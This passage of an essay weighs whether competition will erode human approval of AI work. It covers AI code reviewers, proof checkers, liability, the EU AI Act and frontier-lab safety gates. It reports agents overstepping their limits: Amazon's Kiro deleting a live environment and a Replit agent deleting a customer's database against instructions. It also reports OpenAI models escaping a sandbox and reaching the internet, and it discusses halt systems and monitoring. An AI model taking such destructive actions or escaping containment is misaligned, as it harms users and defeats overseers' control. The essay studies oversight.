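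Anthropic also compared real sessions from May and June 2026. In sessions that the company's safety systems had flagged, a model scored how much harm each action did and how explicitly the user had asked for it. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a live database, appeared in 6.3 percent of the manually approved sessions and 2.4 percent of the auto mode sessions.

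These percentages favour auto mode, but they cover only flagged sessions. If the safety systems had flagged 1 percent of manual sessions and 3 percent of auto mode sessions, serious harm would have been slightly more common in auto mode overall. Users also chose their own mode and may have used auto mode for safer work.

Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure, the live systems that a business depends on. In Vorwerck's article, an engineer at the payroll company Gusto checks every action by hand when an agent is working on production infrastructure, and a manager at Garner Health doesn't let auto mode approve messages to other people. At Nuro, which develops self-driving technology, an engineer let an agent work from 10 p.m. to 5 a.m. and found three pull requests in the morning. His team gives agents overnight jobs when the agent can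 measure its own progress, for example by a score on a driving test. Anthropic picked the customers in the article, so their experiences aren't evidence of how well auto mode usually works.

### Models that review code

Auto mode checks whether an action is safe, not whether the resulting code works. Other AI tools review the code, and in late 2026 they began to approve it too. In September, GitHub's *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* (2026) announced that Copilot's approval could count towards the approvals a project requires. The feature is off by default, and administrators choose which files it covers. When Anthropic launched its own code reviewer, its *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* described approval as "still a human call". But in November, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Ship* (2026) announced a tool that can approve routine changes under a policy the team writes.

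*(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) is the largest independent test of what such reviewers catch. It is independent of Anthropic, whose model scored best, but most of its authors work at Microsoft, which owns GitHub and whose software ran the tests. The study used 1,000 bugs from 98 public projects. Human reviewers had caught half of the bugs before the code was merged, and people found the other half afterwards. Each AI reviewer received the original change, without being told that it contained a bug, and wrote a ranked list of problems. The best model, Claude Opus 5, identified the known bug in its first five comments 71.9 percent of the time. Its reviews took about ten minutes and cost about $3 each. A model from five months earlier identified the bug 47.7 percent of the time.

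| Reviewer | Bugs caught before merge | Bugs missed |
|---|---|---|
| Person alone | 50% | 50% |
| Claude Opus 5 alone | 71.9% | 28.1% |
| Both | 82.1% | 17.9% |

The researchers set the 50 percent figure for people, rather than measuring it, by choosing equal numbers of bugs that reviewers had caught and missed. With this mix, replacing the person with the AI reviewer would mean fewer missed bugs, but a team that already uses both would miss 57 percent more if it dropped the person.

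The AI review also changes when human review is worth its cost. In the earlier example, a review cost $12 and one item in 20 had a defect. If we ignore delay, a person who catches half of all defects is worth paying when a missed defect costs more than $480. After the AI reviewer has checked the code, the same person catches only another 10 percent of the defects, so the threshold rises to about $2,350. A team could therefore reasonably stop reviewing small changes by hand and keep human review for the payment system.

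This reasoning is riskier for private code. On 800 further tasks from two large company repositories, performance dropped by up to 25.5 percent. One reason is that only 22.8 percent of the bugs were visible in the changed lines, compared with 46.1 percent in the public projects. To catch the rest, the reviewer needed to know how other parts of the system worked. Human reviewers were better at catching hard-to-maintain code, while the AI reviewers were better at catching severe bugs.

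An older set of models did much worse in *CR-Bench-v2* (Pereira, Sinha and colleagues, 2026), which used 174 defects from Python projects. The best systems found about a third of them, and Google's Gemini Code Assist found 8.1 percent. Newer models probably account for much of the difference between these results and Yang and colleagues', because GPT-5-mini performed about the same in both tests. It found 33.7 percent of the defects in *CR-Bench-v2* when it could revise its review, and 33.4 percent of the bugs in Yang and colleagues' test that people had discovered after the code was merged. Opus 5 found 64.2 percent of those later-discovered bugs.

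Gemini Code Assist missed nearly all of the known defects, even though 78 percent of its comments were useful. A team that judges an AI reviewer by whether its comments seem sensible could badly overestimate how many defects it catches.

AI reviewers can also object to correct code. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026) found that more elaborate instructions can make a model criticise correct code more often. If the reviewer can block a merge, each false alarm means more work for the author or the author's agent. According to InfoQ's *Anthropic Says Nobody Needs a Mental Model of Claude Code* (2026), one pull request at Anthropic went through more than fifty rounds of review overnight.

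#### Whether the reviewer shares the author's mistakes

A second check adds little if it fails in the same cases as the first, as the three approvals at Citibank did. An AI reviewer may have learned from much the same text as the AI whose work it checks, and often the two are the same model. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models' errors were more alike when the models were more accurate or came from the same developer. On one set of tests, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60 percent of the time, compared with a third of the time if they had guessed randomly among the three wrong answers.

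*When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) tested this with 150 errors planted in 30 pieces of code, tutorials and presentation scripts that Claude had written. Two separate reviews by Claude found 42.7 percent of the errors, while one by Claude and one by GPT-5.4 together found 56.7 percent. But two reviews by GPT-5.4 did nearly as well as the mixed pair, and chance could explain the difference, so GPT-5.4 may simply have been the better reviewer. The study is also small, and an automatic matching program decided which errors each review had found, with nobody checking its decisions by hand.

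Yang and colleagues found no benefit from mixing models. A single review by GPT-5.6 Sol caught about 57 percent of the bugs. Pooling three of its reviews caught 61 percent, and pooling reviews by three different models caught 60 percent, at more than three times the cost of one review. If the three models had missed bugs independently, fewer than 10 percent would have escaped all three. Some correct findings may have been lost when an agent merged the lists, but most of the gap probably comes from bugs that are hard for all of these models to find.

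Shared information can cause shared errors too. In one task, a code comment and the pull request description both gave the code's intended behavior. The code did something else, but every model accepted it. A reviewer that ran the code might have noticed, but running code made up only about 8 percent of the AI reviewers' steps.

Neither study settles whether a model overlooks its own natural mistakes. The errors in Song's study were planted, and many of the changes in Yang and colleagues' test date from before coding agents existed. *Claude Reviewing Claude*, by the developer paddo (2026), offers some evidence from real work. In 51 cases a second model reviewed a change that Claude had already passed, and in 29 it found a serious bug. But another review by Claude might also have found some of those bugs. Using a different model is a reasonable precaution if it is equally capable, but a team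 shouldn't count it as an independent reviewer.

#### How Anthropic divides the work

*How the Claude Code team does code review* (Osmani, Lunt and Wang, 2026) shows why AI companies want these tools. The number of changes merged into Anthropic's main code repository each day rose from about 2,500 in May 2026 to more than 30,000 in September. At 12 minutes each, reviewing 30,000 changes would take 6,000 hours a day, the work of 750 full-time reviewers.

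The Claude Code team runs automatic tests and AI reviews on every pull request in its own repository. A classifier then decides whether the change needs zero, one or two human approvals, though changes to some files always need at least one. The team releases new features to Anthropic staff first and can quickly switch them off. The team wants most changes to involve at most one person, who may be the author, without an increase in reverts or incidents.

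From June to September, the number of merged pull requests more than doubled, while the share that the team reverted fell by more than 40 percent. With exactly twice as many merges and a 40 percent lower share, the total number of reverts would have risen by 20 percent. These are the company's own figures, and counting reverts leaves out faults that nobody has found, as it did at the company that moved most of its review to bots. The team also changed its tests and releases, so the result can't be credited to the AI reviewer alone. But it suggests that a team can greatly reduce how much code people read without an immediate rise in the share of changes it reverts, at least if it can undo mistakes quickly.

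In *Maybe We Shouldn't Be Reviewing All This Code*, Laycock (2026), the chief technology officer of the consultancy Thoughtworks, objects to replacing the human reviewer with an agent, a practice she calls "automating the ceremony". She would rather have people discuss the design before anyone writes the code, automate whatever tests can settle, and keep human review for exceptions such as a sensitive security boundary.

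### Proof checkers

In mathematics, software can verify some work instead of only estimating whether it is right. In October 2026 OpenAI posted 722 mathematics manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions or progress on 372 problems. Retraction Watch (2026) reported in *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* that the company withdrew the three over a sign error. The Xena Project (2026), which promotes computer-checkable proofs among mathematicians, reported in *...and the proof is checked in Lean* that about 45 percent of the manuscripts came with code for such a proof.

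Lean is a programming language for writing mathematical statements and their proofs. A small program called the kernel checks that each step of a proof follows from the axioms and from definitions and results that Lean has already checked. If a sign error makes a step invalid, the kernel rejects the proof. The check doesn't depend on who wrote the proof or how confident they were, so a misunderstanding shared by the author and reviewer can't get an invalid step accepted.

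Software can fully check some proofs that human referees can't. In 1998 Thomas Hales announced a proof of the Kepler conjecture, which says that no arrangement of equal balls fills space more densely than the way grocers usually stack oranges. A panel of 12 referees worked on it for years and reported that they were 99 percent certain it was correct but could not check all the computer calculations. Hales then led a project to write a proof that software could check, using two older systems similar to Lean, and completed it in 2014. Writing such proofs used to take so much expert work that few mathematicians did it, but AI models can now write many of them.

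People still have to read the statement of the theorem and the definitions it uses. Lean can confirm that a proof establishes the formal statement, but not that the formal statement expresses what the mathematician meant. For example, Lean's standard subtraction for the natural numbers (0, 1, 2 and so on) never goes below zero, so 3 − 5 equals 0. Lean's main library also defines division by zero as 0. These conventions are convenient and do not make Lean inconsistent, but someone who forgets them may write down a different theorem from the one they intended. Similarly, if the wrong sign is in the statement instead of the proof, Lean may accept a valid proof of the wrong result.

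Lean can't determine whether a result is new or interesting either. In *New Math from OpenAI*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) recounts that OpenAI gave its model about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt. A mathematician still has to check whether anyone has already solved a problem, whether the "progress" on it is substantial, and whether the method would help with anything else.

Reading a theorem's statement usually takes far less time than checking its proof, and the time doesn't grow with the length of the proof. Suppose an expert needs 20 hours to check an ordinary manuscript, but only one hour to check the formal statement and definitions of a manuscript with a Lean proof. Checking all 722 manuscripts by hand would take about 14,400 hours. If 45 percent have complete Lean proofs of their main results, the total falls to about 8,300 hours, 96 percent of which is spent on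 the other manuscripts. Amdahl's law applies here too. Even if reading the formal statements took no time, the total would still be about 7,900 hours unless more manuscripts had Lean proofs.

### Where people can specify what is correct

Proofs can check software, as well as mathematics, if someone can state exactly what the software should do. For example, a test of a program that sorts names runs it on a few lists and compares the results with the right answers. A proof can cover every possible list, but its author has to specify that the names come out in alphabetical order and that they are the same names that went in. Without the second condition, a program that always returned an empty list would count as correct.

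CompCert, a compiler that translates C programs into machine instructions, has a proof that most of its translation preserves what the program does. In 2011 researchers at the University of Utah tested it and other compilers with randomly generated programs, and reported more than 325 bugs to compiler developers. The few bugs they found in CompCert were in parts the proof didn't cover, so the researchers' testing was still useful there.

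Human review is therefore easiest to reduce where people can write down what a correct result looks like and software can check it. Citibank's $7.8 million payment was such a case. A team that asks an agent to make a program run faster can specify that the program's output must stay the same. It is much harder to specify what makes a web page easy to use, or what customers want from a new feature. An AI reviewer may give a useful assessment of these questions, but the team has no exact standard to check that assessment against.

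Writing the specification also takes human time, and for a small, one-off change it may take longer than reading the code. The effort is worthwhile when the same specification applies many times, as with a trading firm's credit limits, or when agents keep producing new versions of the same program.

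## Forces that remove, keep or restore human approval

A firm in a hurry can stop reviewing altogether instead of replacing its reviewers with tests or AI models. According to premises 4 and 5 of the competition argument, firms that do this will outcompete the others, and the others will then follow. Two papers about how humanity could gradually lose control to AI make the fullest case for both premises.

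### How a small advantage could grow

*Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), by Hendrycks, the director of the Center for AI Safety, argues that evolution applies to AI agents. Natural selection requires only that individuals vary, that later ones resemble earlier ones, and that some kinds spread faster than others. The paper argues that AI agents meet all three conditions because companies adapt them to different jobs, build new versions from old ones and copy the most successful.

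Hendrycks illustrates the result with a story he calls speculative. At first, people check the AI's output carefully. After months or years without correcting anything, companies drop the checks "in the name of efficiency". Companies and countries that resist the trend lose out to those that don't, so oversight can disappear even if nobody in the story thinks it is a bad idea.

A year without corrections is weak evidence of safety. If an agent makes a disastrous mistake once every three years on average, any given year has a 72 percent chance of passing without one, so a company could easily remove human approval shortly before such a mistake.

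In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) expect firms that keep strict human oversight to suffer a significant disadvantage, perhaps enough to make them uncompetitive. They expect investors to prefer firms that can grow by buying computing power instead of training people. They also note that employers pay taxes on wages and follow safety rules for their staff, but have few such obligations for software. Finally, they predict that firms will stop investing in skills they expect AI to replace. This could affect human review, since a firm that expects AI to review its code in three years has little reason to train a junior engineer to do it. If the AI then performs worse than expected, the firm may have nobody who can take over.

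How fast this would happen depends on the size of the advantage. Suppose that firms without review start with 1 percent of a market and grow faster than the rest by a constant factor each year. The ratio of their sales to everyone else's starts at 1 to 99 and is multiplied by that factor annually, so

years to reach half the market = ln 99 / ln(growth factor)

| Growth advantage per year | Years to go from 1% to 50% of the market |
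|---|---|
| 1% | 462 |
| 5% | 94 |
| 23% | 22 |

The last row uses the advantage from faster review in Chen and Stratton's five-year simulation. A firm would gain less by dropping review, because it would also release more defects. Even with the larger advantage, the takeover lasts two decades, so differences in growth alone eliminate cautious firms slowly.

Imitation could be much faster, because managers can change a rule in an afternoon once they see a rival succeed without it. But they have to guess why the rival succeeded. They will hear about its faster releases long before they hear about a rare disaster, so they may copy a practice that loses money in the long run.

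Kulveit and colleagues also explain why a firm may find it hard to stay cautious if its rivals don't. Suppose two rival firms each earn $10 million a year while both review their AI's work. If one drops review, it earns $12 million and the other earns $6 million. If both drop it, they make more mistakes and neither gains an edge, so each earns $8 million. Each firm therefore earns more by dropping review, whatever the other does, even though both earn more if both keep it than if both drop it.

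Sam Altman appears to have had a similar problem in mind when he considered slowing down OpenAI's research. *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) reports that Altman told staff in September about a possible voluntary safety pause coordinated with rival labs, and said agreement might be difficult. Hendrycks accepts that coordination on an unprecedented scale could prevent this kind of competition.

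Competition can also favour firms that keep human review. A rival took over Knight Capital, for example, the year after its runaway trading. If firms without review grow 5 percent a year faster, that advantage disappears when more than 4.8 percent of them go bankrupt each year from mistakes a reviewer would have caught. Whether competition favours firms with or without review depends on how often such failures happen and who pays for them.

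### The case that unsafe AI is bad business

Narayanan and Kapoor, two Princeton computer scientists, give the main opposing view in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They compare AI to electricity and the internet, which transformed society without becoming independent actors. Their thesis is part description of current AI, part prediction and part recommendation about how to treat it.

They expect change to be slow because inventing a technology is only the first of three steps. The other two, according to a summary on Jotwell, a site where legal scholars review each other's work, are turning the invention into a useful product and persuading organisations to adopt it. If a law firm needs three years to reorganise its work around an AI research tool, having a lawyer spend an hour checking each memo has little effect on which firm finishes first. This reasoning is weaker in software, where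 agents' output has already doubled or tripled at some companies.

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that badly controlled AI is usually too unreliable to be good business. They accept that companies have often competed by neglecting safety, as in meatpacking and early aviation. But they think this happened because other people bore the cost of accidents, and that regulation ended it by making companies pay. They leave military AI out of this analysis, so it doesn't address the argument about weapons.

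The example of the two rival firms shows how a penalty could work. Suppose a regulator fines any firm $3 million for dropping review. A firm that drops it alone then earns $9 million, compared with $10 million if it keeps it. If its rival has already dropped review, the firm earns $5 million by dropping it too and $6 million by keeping it. Keeping review is the better choice in both cases, so neither firm has to trust the other. But the fine has to be larger than the gain from dropping review, and the regulator has to find out which firms have dropped it. Banks are in a similar position, since examiners expect all of them to have two people approve large payments.

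Hendrycks agrees that firms have some economic reasons to make AI safe, but thinks the desire for performance outweighs them. He cites the history of AI design, from IBM's chess computer Deep Blue, which followed rules that people could inspect, to modern systems that learn by themselves in ways even their developers don't fully understand. Developers accepted this loss of transparency in exchange for better results. That is evidence that they trade away some kinds of safety, but not that they drop human approval when a mistake would cost them money.

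Evidence from software firms partly supports both sides. Narayanan and Kapoor predict that a growing share of human work will consist of controlling AI, and review labour rose at the firms that Chen and Stratton studied. But, as Hendrycks would expect, the company that doubled its output let almost a third of its code changes through without human review.

Neither side has given up its position since. In June 2026, Kapoor and Narayanan's newsletter, *AI as Normal Technology*, still described AI as transformative but not superintelligent. Hendrycks has turned to rivalry between countries, though he evidently doesn't think competition is unstoppable. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), which he wrote with Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, proposes that states deter one another from racing for dominance in AI by threatening to sabotage each other's projects.

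*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) examines Kulveit and colleagues' scenario and a similar one, and points out that such accounts assume uninterrupted progress in AI, sometimes without saying so. AI has kept improving quickly so far, so in the argument about approval, this assumption is less doubtful than the assumption that firms gain more from speed than they lose through mistakes.

### Making firms pay for their mistakes

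In the earlier example, a review costs $12, one item in 20 is defective and the reviewer catches 80 percent of defects. Ignoring delay, the review is worth keeping if a missed defect costs more than $300. But if the firm pays only a fifth of the loss from a missed defect and its customers pay the rest, the firm saves money by dropping the review unless the loss exceeds $1,500. If the loss is $1,000, the firm would drop the review, even though the firm and its customers together would be better off if the review stayed.

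Liability law can narrow this gap by making the firm compensate its customers. It works best when the victim can tell what went wrong, identify who caused it and afford to sue. Small losses spread over thousands of people are poorly covered, as are disasters whose damages exceed everything the firm owns.

Ramakrishnan, writing in the *Yale Journal on Regulation*, argues that fear of liability can discourage AI developers from investigating risks, because what they write down may become evidence in a lawsuit. Since society depends on those developers to discover most of the risks, Ramakrishnan considers liability alone inadequate and favours regulation that applies before harm occurs. The same incentive could affect reviews inside a firm. A manager who worries about lawsuits may want a signature on every decision but not want to measure how many bad decisions the signers miss.

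Liability also matters. If the employee who clicked "approve" takes the blame for mistakes, an employer may keep the approval step to have someone to blame. *Humans Outside the Loop* (Tschider, 2024) discusses a scheme that shifts liability from the people in the loop to people outside it. An employer that has to pay whether or not somebody signed gains nothing from a signature given without real review, and has more reason to pay for reviews that catch mistakes.

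### Article 14 and reviews that don't work

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires developers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. High-risk uses include deciding who gets a job, a loan or a place at a university. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, ignore or reverse its output, and stop it. They must also remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's suggestions. Article 26 requires organisations that use these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

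These rules don't generally require a person to approve each decision before it takes effect, though the two-person rule for biometric matches is an exception. For most other high-risk systems, it may be enough for someone to watch and be able to intervene, if that makes oversight effective for the risk involved. The high-risk rules also don't cover most of the work discussed so far, such as merging ordinary code or writing product descriptions.

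The requirements for these uses, like the two-person rule, start to apply in December 2027. For AI built into regulated products such as medical devices, they start in August 2028. Fines can then reach €15 million or 3 percent of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €2 billion could be fined €60 million, enough to pay for a million hours of review at €60 an hour. Few companies will expect the maximum fine, but even a modest chance of it raises the expected cost of dropping human review.

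Ben Green, who studies how governments use algorithms, has a more basic objection to such rules. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he surveyed 41 policies and concluded that people are mostly unable to perform the oversight the policies expect. The requirement can then do harm by making a faulty algorithm look acceptable and letting the agency that chose it shift responsibility to whoever signs off on its output.

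Cigna's 1.2-second reviews and Anthropic's experiment with dangerous commands both fit Green's concern. A firm under pressure to save time can obey a rule that requires approval while making each approval faster. Premise 5 is then formally false, because the approval step remains, but the firm has lost most of the protection that step was supposed to provide.

Green proposes that before agencies rely on human oversight of an algorithm, they justify using the algorithm at all and show evidence that the oversight works. The public could then review that justification. A company could provide similar evidence by testing whether its reviewers catch known errors. Article 14 requires oversight to be effective, which gives regulators a basis for requesting such tests, but it doesn't set a minimum catch rate.

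### Sign-off after a failure

Firms under competitive pressure sometimes restore human approval. Amazon did so after a December 2025 incident in which its coding agent, Kiro, was working on a live system at Amazon Web Services (AWS), the company's cloud business. The *Financial Times* reported that the agent decided to delete and recreate the environment it was working in, and that service was interrupted for 13 hours.

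Amazon disputes that the AI was at fault. It blames a misconfigured role that gave too much access, an error it says could have happened with any tool. It also says the failure affected one service in one of its 39 regions and led to no customer inquiries. Whichever account of the cause is right, Amazon added safeguards after a failure that involved an agent, and one of them was a human check, "mandatory peer review for production access".

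The new check probably covers less than it seems to. The Stack points out that Amazon did not make clear whether the rule applies to agents' access. If a colleague approves an engineer's access once and the engineer then lets an agent work for an hour, nobody has approved the agent's individual actions. An unnamed employee told the *Financial Times* that engineers had let the agent fix a problem without intervention, and called the resulting outages "entirely foreseeable".

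A second report about Amazon is less certain. In March 2026, its shopping site had failures, including one that kept customers from checking out for nearly six hours. According to the *Financial Times* article *Amazon holds engineering meeting following AI-related outages*, senior vice president Dave Treadwell wrote in a briefing note that junior and mid-level engineers needed a more senior engineer to sign off on any AI-assisted changes. Amazon denies introducing new approval requirements for engineers who use AI tools. It says that only one of the incidents involved an AI tool, which had given an engineer bad advice based on an outdated internal wiki, and that none involved code written by AI.

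*Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) compares these accounts with internal documents obtained by CNBC. Treadwell wrote that best practices for generative AI were not yet fully established, and that the company would add "controlled friction" to changes in the most critical parts of the shopping site. His note may have described a plan that never became a general rule, or a rule that applied to only one division. The evidence so far confirms restored approval only for the peer review at AWS, not for the sign-off by senior engineers.

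Firms can also respond to a failure without adding approvals. In July 2025, an agent made by the software company Replit deleted a customer's live database, although the customer had told it not to change anything. Replit's chief executive promised to separate test databases from live ones automatically and to add a mode in which the agent could plan but not act. Unlike an extra approval prompt, the separation protects users who approve everything without reading it.

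Nobody knows how common either response is, because a company that quietly stops reviewing its agents' work doesn't make the news the way an outage at Amazon does. Still, these cases suggest a cycle in which a firm relaxes its checks while nothing goes wrong and tightens them after a failure. The pressure for speed also returns quickly. *Amazon rewrites its software engineering playbook* (Bishop, 2026) reports that by November 2026 a team at AWS had taken an AI model from concept to public release in less than a week. The report also describes new guidelines that judge Amazon's engineers more by results for customers than by how much AI they use. That should give them less reason to skip review than a target for the number of changes would.

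### Nuclear launch

Governments have kept human approval for launching nuclear weapons, where a rival's speed is most frightening. A missile launched from Russia would take about half an hour to reach the United States, and one from a nearby submarine could take much less. After officers detect and assess an attack, the president may have ten minutes or less to decide whether to launch American missiles before incoming warheads destroy them.

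A computer could order a nuclear launch within seconds, but early-warning systems have given false alarms, in the United States in 1979 and 1980 and in the Soviet Union in 1983. In 1983, a Soviet satellite system reported sunlight reflected from clouds as missiles, and the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged the warning false. If an automatic system had a 1 percent chance each year of launching by mistake, the chance of at least one mistaken launch over 50 years would be 39 percent.

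Nuclear powers have also spent heavily to make a late decision less damaging. Submarines hidden at sea can retaliate after an attack has destroyed every missile on land, so a president who waits can still respond. A country without such submarines has more reason to fear delay. The trading firm, by contrast, can't recover a trade that it lost by a few microseconds.

In November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The United States, Britain and France had made a similar commitment in 2022. The statement by Biden and Xi is not a treaty and doesn't provide for inspections. It covers only the decision to use the weapons, so either country could let AI analyse the warnings and recommend a response. A president who sees only the AI's summary might then be in the same position as the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado.

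Still, the example shows that even intense rivalry doesn't always remove human approval. It is limited evidence about companies, because two governments can reach an agreement more easily than hundreds of firms can, and a slightly faster launch procedure doesn't give either government a daily commercial advantage.

### Reviews before a model's release

AI developers have their own approval gates, which apply to whole models rather than single actions. Under its *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025, OpenAI does not release a model with "High" capability in a dangerous area until it has sufficiently reduced the risks. A group of senior staff recommends safeguards, the company's leadership accepts or rejects them, and a board committee oversees the decisions. For models with "Critical" capability, the safeguards must be in place during development.

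In 2026, incidents led OpenAI to add earlier checks. Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, reports that OpenAI paused frontier training efforts in August after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it. The two-week pause covered some of the company's reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from scored attempts at tasks. Another pause ran from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited internet access. In late September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any reinforcement learning run on a frontier model. A safety case, as used in aviation and nuclear power, is an evidence-based argument that a system's risks are acceptable. OpenAI says it is still working towards that standard.

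OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, divides a model's life into research, use by staff and release to the public. A model must pass a review before moving to the next stage. Frontier training runs without live internet access, and a central system can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of a halt order. A Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (2026), adds that a job stops automatically if monitoring detects that the model has reached the internet.

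The halt system adds no delay while nothing is wrong. At the rate Knight lost money, a 35-second delay would have cost about $6 million. But the 35 seconds start when someone gives the order, so they don't include the time it takes to notice a problem and decide to act. The fastest intruder CrowdStrike observed reached a second machine in just 27 seconds. Stopping a model's output also doesn't undo the actions it has already taken.

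The reviews between stages probably slow development only a little now. Suppose a model takes 26 weeks to develop and its review takes two. The review makes up 7 percent of the 28 weeks, and researchers can work on the next model in the meantime. If AI made development ten times faster, the same review would take up 43 percent of the total, so the Amdahl's-law argument for removing oversight could eventually apply to these reviews as well. But even a company that released a new model every month would need only 12 reviews a year and could assign many people to each.

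Continuous monitoring may reduce output more than the two pauses did. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* describes an ongoing increase in computing use. On a fixed computing budget, using 20 percent more for each job would leave the company able to do about 17 percent less work. The two pauses lasted about 25 days in total, or 7 percent of a year, and the first stopped only part of the training.

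OpenAI accepted these costs without an agreement with its rivals. Days before the monitoring announcement, Anthropic, its closest competitor, had argued that its own safeguards were strong enough that it did not need to slow down. Yet OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra within about a month of the August pause, and demand was so high that it temporarily stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 plan. A leading company with more customers than it can serve can evidently withstand a short pause, but this is much weaker evidence about whether a company in third place could withstand a six-month one.

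OpenAI's 2025 framework also lets the company adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, according to AINews' *OpenAI Updates Safety Framework, Signals Flexibility Amid AI Race*. This is close to what premise 5 predicts, although the provision permits weaker safeguards and doesn't require them. Laws that bind every developer would leave less room for such adjustments. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) published a separate framework explaining how its practices align with California's law on frontier AI and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, and those obligations don't lapse when a competitor has weaker safeguards.
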